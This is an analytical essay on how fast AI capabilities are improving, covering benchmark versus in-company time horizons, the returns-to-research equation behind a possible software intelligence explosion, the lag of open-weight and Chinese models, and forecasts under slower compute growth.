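*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and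 9 minutes at Google.

The benchmark side of this comparison comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons, not from METR's own measurements. In May 2026, METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam is criticizing a common extrapolation from METR's results as much as the results themselves.

The companies' reports support his broader point that real work is harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that success rates rose between January and July, but that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose result was uncertain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of it.

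Performance also varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents finished tasks without help in OpenAI's November follow-up. The last two columns below are rough estimates from fitting the two success rates with the kind of curve METR uses, treating the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours.

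| Month in 2026 | Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | Implied horizon at 50% | Implied horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and it has barely changed since March. This fits his claim that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecasts predicted. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the four to seven months that Tadepalli gives for METR's benchmark trend. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

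That conclusion is tentative, because the curve reaches 80% only when extended to tasks much shorter than any in the table. The Rundown AI also points out that the mix of tasks changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give to agents, and that would raise the success rate even if the models had stayed the same.

### Replies to Naam

The first of three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI might not be the right measure. This objection is a good reason to doubt the exact ratios, since an error in converting scores to hours could change them a lot, but it doesn't explain why agents do so much worse on OpenAI's own tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

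Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers assign are impossible. No agent can reach an 80% success rate if more than a fifth of its tasks have no solution, however short the tasks are. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise the implied October horizon from 16 minutes to about 33. If 30% were impossible, it would rise to about 77. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two to five, but probably not for all of a 33-fold gap.

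Public benchmarks give little support to the last objection, that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering version of the ECI, compared with 164 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the general index. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" a task allows for human supervision, so this estimate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

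The best explanation may be in METR's own description of its tests. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of an existing codebase. The people METR timed for comparison were also new to the tasks. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job. If a company's own researcher needed only a fifth as long, a benchmark horizon of ten hours would correspond to two hours of that researcher's work.

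This would explain why the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. The gap could also stay roughly constant while both horizons grow. Benchmarks would then exaggerate what models can do today, but not how fast they improve. OpenAI's figures are consistent with a constant gap at 50% success but not at 80%.

AI may be improving more slowly at work that requires judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new tests that METR published in November. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains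 in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, which might take months to prove right or wrong.

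## Whether each further gain takes more research than the last

Bloom and colleagues found that chips became denser at a steady rate for decades only because companies kept adding researchers. AI progress may depend on industry growth in the same way. But if gains do not get harder to find, or if AI can do the extra research itself, progress could outpace the industry's growth.

### The research equation

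Economists usually study this question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, it takes the form

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research input, which can include the work of people and AI systems as well as computing power for experiments. θ is a constant that depends on the units.

λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

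β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as the easy ideas run out. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = θ × R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, g_R, and A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

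g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes AI four times as efficient.

Each further gain takes more research than the last whenever β is above 0, and r determines how much more. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow 2.7-fold if r is 0.7, but only 1.4-fold if r is 2.

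An industry with a high r still needs to grow as long as people do the research. Chip density rose by about 35% a year while chip research grew by about 7%, which implies an r of about 5. Progress in chips still depended on hiring, because increases in chip density did not add researchers in the same proportion.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the growth equation gives

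g_A = θ × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each gain in AI adds more research capacity than the next gain requires. The growth rate then rises as AI improves, even without new chips or staff. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table shows what happens if λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months.

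| r | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Time for a doubling after the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% longer | 13 months |
| 0.96 | 1.5% longer | 3.5 months |
| 2.0 | 16% shorter | 16 days |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months, which no real technology could achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, because the time for each pass through the feedback loop would have to approach zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential even if that time did not approach zero.

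An r below 1 does not rule out a large speed-up either. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a calculation with r at 0.7 in which fully automating AI research still brings 3.5 years of progress in the first year, with no increase in computing power. Automation can greatly increase the amount of research all at once, even if each further gain then takes too much research to sustain the new pace.

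These results depend on treating research as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, many copies of a mediocre AI researcher may be unable to replace a good one.

The equation also uses the same λ for AI researchers as for people. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. If copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, their λ could be lower than a human team's, and halving λ would halve r.

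Researchers estimate r from years when progress was fairly steady. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio of growth rates but do not expect it to hold if AI begins to speed up its own development.

### Why the answer changes with the efficiency estimate

Calculating r requires only two numbers, the growth rates of efficiency and research input. Both are log rates, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For example, efficiency that triples in a year has a log rate of about 1.10.

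The third column below uses an assumed log growth rate of 1.15 for research input (about 3.2-fold a year), the top of the range Tadepalli considers for research labor. The last column uses his central figure of 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Log rate | r if research grows 3.2-fold a year | r if research grows 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
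| 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.68 |

All three efficiency rates are plausible. The first is close to the estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun when better data is included, the second is the best-known estimate for language models, and the third is Epoch AI's best guess. With research growing 3.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's full range of 2 to 50 gives an r from 0.6 to 3.4, so the same equation can predict either a gradual slowdown or runaway progress.

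Research input is hard to measure too. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth rates of staff, experimental computing power and AI research labor, each weighted by its share of spending, but companies do not publish those shares. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so a measure based on headcount could miss much of the recent growth in research input and make r look too high.

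### What more computers and researchers achieved in the past

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked for a relationship between progress and inputs over several decades. They estimated the total stock of US computing power, K, from official figures on investment in computers, the falling price of computation and the rate at which machines wear out. L is the number of people in relevant occupations. Their formula is

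output = productivity × K^0.20 × L^0.80

These exponents are based on standard economic theory and were not chosen to fit the data. Under that theory, an input's exponent should equal its share of the value an industry produces, and research organizations pay about 80% of that value to their staff.

The formula explains why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing power doubled every two. With an exponent of 0.20, five doublings of computing power produce one doubling of output. Ten times as many computers with the same number of researchers would raise output by only 58%.

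Performance on AI tests rose much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on an index of thousands of tests. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took a growing share of all computing power. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If the computing power available for AI doubled every six months, as the computing power behind leading models did in that period, output would double every 2.5 years under the formula.

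This makes the formula fit the tests better, but only by replacing the measured stock of computers with an assumed one. The exponents may also be wrong for today's frontier companies, which seem to spend more on research compute than on staff. The formula has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, so it does not give an estimate of r. It does suggest that, until recently, more chips brought much less progress when the number of researchers stayed the same.

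### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimated r directly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by comparing the speed of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers. Tadepalli lists their range alongside earlier and later estimates.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
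| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli's estimate for running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. Chess and computer vision may also be poor guides to frontier language models, which use far more compute and depend heavily on new kinds of data.

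Tadepalli's own estimate uses the compute needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. One of his sources is the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. He combines this with estimates for training and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

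In his model, runaway progress happens only if AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do both improve fast enough. If AI cannot do some necessary tasks, people have to do them, and those tasks eventually limit the whole process. If AI learns to do more tasks but does not become more efficient, a company has to spread the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Counting only horizon growth from better software, he gets a ratio of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), where anything above 1 is fast enough.

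That ratio is probably less reliable than it looks, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. If the remaining human work is mostly choosing goals and judging ideas, models with a longer time horizon might automate much less of it.

Tadepalli also varied all his inputs at random within their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials, a figure he warns is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of trials. Runaway progress occurred in none of the fifth of trials with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore do more to settle the question than better measurements of anything else in his model.

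### The strength of the whole feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three links. Research raises efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and greater capability raises the amount of effective research. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if

r × (capability gained from efficiency) × (research gained from capability) > 1

They ask only whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, which has caused a lot of confusion. Some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself, while others reserve it for full automation.

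The researchers assume for the first link that efficiency and research input each triple every year, which gives an r of 1. They use the ECI for the second link. It rises by roughly 6.5 points when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold, or one unit on the natural log scale. The third link must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

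Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching models would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%. The recent average gain per point appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear how much AI helped engineers. Even if Anthropic staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, the average gain is about 9% per point.

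The recent benefit per point may be larger than the average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising. The staff surveys provide a rough check. Staff estimated a speed-up of about two times with Opus 4.6 and four times with Mythos Preview, and the step between the two models represented about six months of progress. At 14 points a year, the speed-up doubled over 7 points, or grew about 10% per point. This is still below 15%, and the surveys probably exaggerate the benefit.

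### Naam's estimate and the choice of axes

Naam is more skeptical in his September essay. He uses a chart based on the model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the feedback loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". The gap is much smaller under the 9% figure, since 15% is less than twice 9%.

Lower estimates of how much AI helps researchers can produce a range like Naam's. The table shows the results of the three-link formula for the same 16 points. The last column also includes Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, because making researchers faster does not give them more computing power for experiments.

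| Researcher speed-up | Increase in loop strength needed if research depends only on labor | Increase needed with an exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, from the staff survey | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.5, Kwa's central estimate | 2.7 times | 4.9 times |
| 1.55, Greenblatt's guess | 5.6 times | 10 times |

So Naam's range is reasonable if the staff survey's estimate is far too high. The range also depends on r being 1, and doubling r would halve every figure in the table.

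Smith's broader case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) has four parts: OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of research; each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the last; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power; and there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's November assessment has since weakened the last point, at least for Anthropic, although it does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

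Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that the research spending needed for each unit of progress has risen. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, he says, AI can check its answers, work persistently and combine ideas from different areas, so it may find many easy gains that people have missed.

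The claim that progress takes exponentially more resources depends partly on how one draws the graph. On the ECI, multiplying effective compute by ten adds about 15 points, whether the initial training run is small or huge. Returns therefore seem to collapse when the graph shows compute on a linear axis, but the same data form a roughly straight line when the axis is logarithmic.

Changing the scale of the capability axis can even reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so 1% more effective compute yields about 6.5% more capability. On that scale, the same models show steeply increasing returns. The ECI has no natural unit, so these graphs can't show whether AI research is getting harder.

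Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is less vulnerable to this objection. If each ECI point were half as large, a given efficiency gain would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much to research, so the two changes would cancel out. His estimate therefore depends less on the axes than on r and on how much AI helps researchers, both of which are uncertain.

A loop too weak to sustain itself would still add to the gains from industry growth, but the acceleration would eventually fade if that growth stopped. Naam himself expects AI to improve very quickly compared with nearly any other technology.

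### Methods that gain value as training runs grow

Scale-dependent innovations can make r look too high, because a company doing AI research on a fixed number of chips would not get the part of the efficiency gain that comes from larger training runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but expects the correction to be small. He illustrates it with invented numbers, supposing that the mixture-of-experts method makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it and four times as efficient after training runs have grown 1,000-fold. Attributing the whole fourfold gain to research would greatly overstate r.

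He thinks AI companies avoid most of this error because they compare new methods with recent ones. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company measures a gain of about 3.3 times.

The company would get a fairer estimate of r by testing the 2026 methods with the 2025 amount of compute. If the older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The logarithm of this gain is 24% smaller than in the original estimate, so r also falls by 24%.

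Comparing methods more often reduces the error, because training runs grow less between comparisons. If discoveries and compute growth were both spread evenly over the year, comparing methods every three months would reduce the correction in this example from 24% to about 7%. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the data needed to check.

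A correction of that size could still lower an estimate from above 1 to below 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would fall to about 0.81 with the yearly correction and 0.99 with the quarterly one. Davidson's argument also applies mainly to measurements that companies make internally, while most published estimates of r come from outsiders who compare models over several years. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimates that pretraining progress is 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research input triples each year, r would be about 0.83 at frontier scale and 0.37 at small scale.

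The small-scale figure may be too pessimistic for a company with a large but fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected training runs to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that work best at a constant scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would search for different ideas, and we cannot tell from past data how many they would find.

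## What happens where computing power is scarce or its growth slows

The AI industry's inputs and its models' abilities have risen together for years, so it is hard to tell how much the abilities depend on the inputs. Cases where the two diverge are more useful. Some developers have built good models with far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, and researchers have forecast what would happen if computing power grew more slowly for everyone.

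### The gap in compute and the gap in ability

Most of the developers with little compute are Chinese companies, publish open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), or both. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Between the two countries, the US advantage in AI compute is about nine to one, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

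The gap in ability looks much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so release-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are. A lag also does not always reflect a shortage of chips. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, and it came from Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies.

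Other researchers have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI uses the ECI, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares how well models carry out cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private so that developers cannot train on their questions.

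| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of many tests, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

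The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new ones. The lag also varies between skills. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier at cyberattacks. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the model scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

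### Why ten times less compute can mean a lag of months

The AI frontier moves so fast that a developer with a tenth of the leading developers' compute would be a fairly short time behind them, rather than years.

Suppose the leading companies' training compute grows fourfold a year and their algorithmic efficiency threefold. Suppose also that a smaller developer always has a tenth of their compute, for both training and research. If it has to find every method itself, it makes the same progress as the leaders about 1.7 years later. That is how long its compute takes to grow tenfold at fourfold growth a year (log(10) / log(4)).

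If the developer can copy the leaders' methods immediately, only the tenfold gap in training compute remains. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so the developer makes up the difference in log(10) / log(12), or about 0.9 years. Distillation could shorten the lag.

| What the smaller developer can use | Lag |
|---|---|
| Only methods from its own research | 20 months |
| The leaders' methods as well | 11 months |
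| The leaders' methods, and distillation that cuts the compute needed to a third | 6 months |

The last two rows are close to the lags on private and public benchmarks. The match may be partly luck, because the compute gap differs between companies and copying takes time. But the calculation shows that a lag of a few months can occur even if compute is very important, provided smaller developers can learn from larger ones.

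### Invention, copying and distillation

Epoch AI's April analysis covers three ways a developer could make up for a shortage of compute: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than its rivals, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold when everyone uses the same method.

Chinese companies have invented several methods that save compute. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes how DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, and how Z.ai then adopted the technique. Moonshot changed how a network's layers pass on information and, in its own experiments, matched the usual design with 20% less training compute. Offsetting a tenfold gap in compute would take about ten independent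 gains of that size, and richer companies could adopt each one after publication.

Scarce compute may push a developer to try riskier ideas, but testing whether they work at scale takes compute. Richer companies can also hire more easily. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore doubts that smaller developers find new methods faster.

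Copying a method is quicker than inventing it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind the frontier when it came out the following January. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. However, a developer that learns of a method still has to work out the details and complete a new training run, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy everything they need.

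Distillation probably helps smaller developers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though the evidence is patchy.

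Training smaller models on a stronger model's outputs has limits, though. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, R1 scored 71.5%. Models trained on its outputs scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and only 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Developers also seem to need their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning models. Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning on K3.1 Pro than on K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

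Epoch AI concludes that these methods together narrow a tenfold gap but probably do not close it.

### Following and leading

The success of smaller developers is evidence against the simple computing-power view that a model's ability depends only on its training compute. It does not refute the more careful version, because these developers benefit from experiments and models that richer companies paid for. If OpenAI and Anthropic had spent a tenth as much, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had weaker models to learn from.

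So far, no developer with little compute has repeatedly advanced the frontier. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

A partial test may now be under way. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to stop Chinese developers from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*. If Chinese developers' lag behind American ones grows from a few months to a year or more, that would suggest that access to American technology had kept them close. It would not show whether compute or distillation mattered more, because the restrictions affect both.

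### A forecast for slower growth in compute

A slowdown that affected every developer would be more informative, since none could copy a richer leader. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect time horizons. It starts from the observation that time horizons and compute for research and development both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

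They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. The growth rate of the time horizon, g_Y, is then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where g_C and g_A are the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For efficiency, they use Jones's research equation with research compute as the only input, so the growth rate of efficiency settles at r, the returns to research, times that of research compute. If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, g, substituting this into the first equation gives

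g_Y = γ × (1 + r) × g

Because time horizons and compute both grew steadily, γ must have been roughly constant. Time horizons should therefore grow in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute should halve the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45 and that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the log growth rates are 1.39 for compute and 1.25 for efficiency. Multiplying their sum by γ gives about 1.2, so time horizons double about every seven months, as METR had found. If compute grew only twofold a year, both log rates would eventually halve, and time horizons would double every 14 months.

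Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Time horizons rose in roughly straight lines on a logarithmic graph over about four tenfold increases in compute. The researchers do not treat this result as decisive, because the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models and the test covers only two families.

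They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending plans, as reported in 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80%, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the existing trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If γ also falls as models grow, even a one-week horizon at 50% would arrive seven years late instead of two.

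### The assumption about research

These long delays depend on the assumption that research compute is the only input to better methods. Under that assumption, software alone could not produce rapid progress, because with a fixed supply of chips, gains would keep slowing however many human or AI researchers a company had. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only while compute is the main bottleneck.

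The table shows what happens under different assumptions if compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year.

| What happens to algorithmic efficiency | Time for time horizons to double |
|---|---|
| Its growth depends only on research compute | 14 months |
| Its growth also depends on human researchers, who grow 1.6-fold a year | 13 months |
| It keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 9 months |

The middle row uses the researchers' alternative formula, which gives labor twice the weight of compute in research. Adding people barely changes the result because their number grows slowly, but AI labor could grow much faster. Under this formula, research labor would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep time horizons doubling every seven months. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in research labor at Anthropic suggests that one such year is possible, but the increase would have to recur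 every year while compute growth stayed low.

### The record since the forecast

The predicted slowdown in computing growth has not begun, so no one can yet check whether it will cause the predicted delays. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and projects similar growth in 2026.

By the same formula, however, faster growth in time horizons should require faster growth in compute. Mozilla finds that the time horizons of closed models have been doubling every 5.5 months. If fourfold yearly growth in compute produced a doubling every seven months, a doubling every 5.5 months would take nearly sixfold yearly growth, more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

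METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace is a more demanding test. If time horizons followed the same pattern, compute growth would have to rise from fourfold to 16-fold a year. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from about $3 billion to nearly $10 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026, a rate of about 11-fold a year. But much of that presumably paid for serving customers, and some came too late to explain an acceleration that began in late 2025.

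The record so far suggests that compute is not the only input that matters for research. This evidence is weak because Anthropic does not publish its research compute, and a large enough increase in that compute could still explain the faster pace.

### How long spending can keep growing

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025 they used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If two companies with a combined 20% share grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total.

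The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of total computing power, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion to $8 trillion in three years, or about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

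Computing power is constrained by more than money. The Carnegie Endowment cites limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition in the United States. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* also cites shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. AI already uses about half of available memory capacity, according to estimates by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December.

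Investors have also become more nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for construction, though they do not stop it by themselves. This matters more now because, as Epoch AI notes, AI spending consumes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits.

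If spending stopped rising, compute would still grow, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. If chips improved by 49% a year and old ones stayed in use, the world's AI compute, which tripled in 2025, would double in the first year of flat spending and grow about 1.6-fold in the third. Growth would eventually settle at 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, if the leading companies kept the same share of compute, Whitfill's formula implies that time horizons would double about every 24 months instead of every seven.

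Such slowdowns are easy to predict too early. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, earlier reported signs that growth in the compute used for the largest models was slowing, but developers have since carried out far larger training runs.

### What happened after the telecoms crash

The telecoms industry has already been through an investment boom and collapse. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber for internet traffic that many expected to double every few months, but it doubled about once a year. When investors lost confidence, capital spending by US telecoms companies fell by roughly half within a few years. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fiber lay unused.

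Fiber-optic technology kept improving, but more slowly. By common engineering estimates, the amount of data that a commercial system could send through a single fiber roughly doubled each year in the late 1990s, then grew by about 20% a year during the 2000s. The crash was probably only part of the reason. Much of the earlier gain had come from sending many colors of light through the same fiber, and engineers had already made the easiest improvements of that kind.

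Users noticed the slowdown much less than the builders did. Internet traffic kept growing quickly because surviving companies could buy unused fiber cheaply and connect better equipment to it.

An AI crash could similarly leave behind cheap chips, which would help researchers who cannot afford them now. But fiber lasts for decades, while an AI chip can become uneconomical to run within a few years as newer chips improve. Surplus chips would therefore support progress for a much shorter time, unless companies kept paying for new ones.
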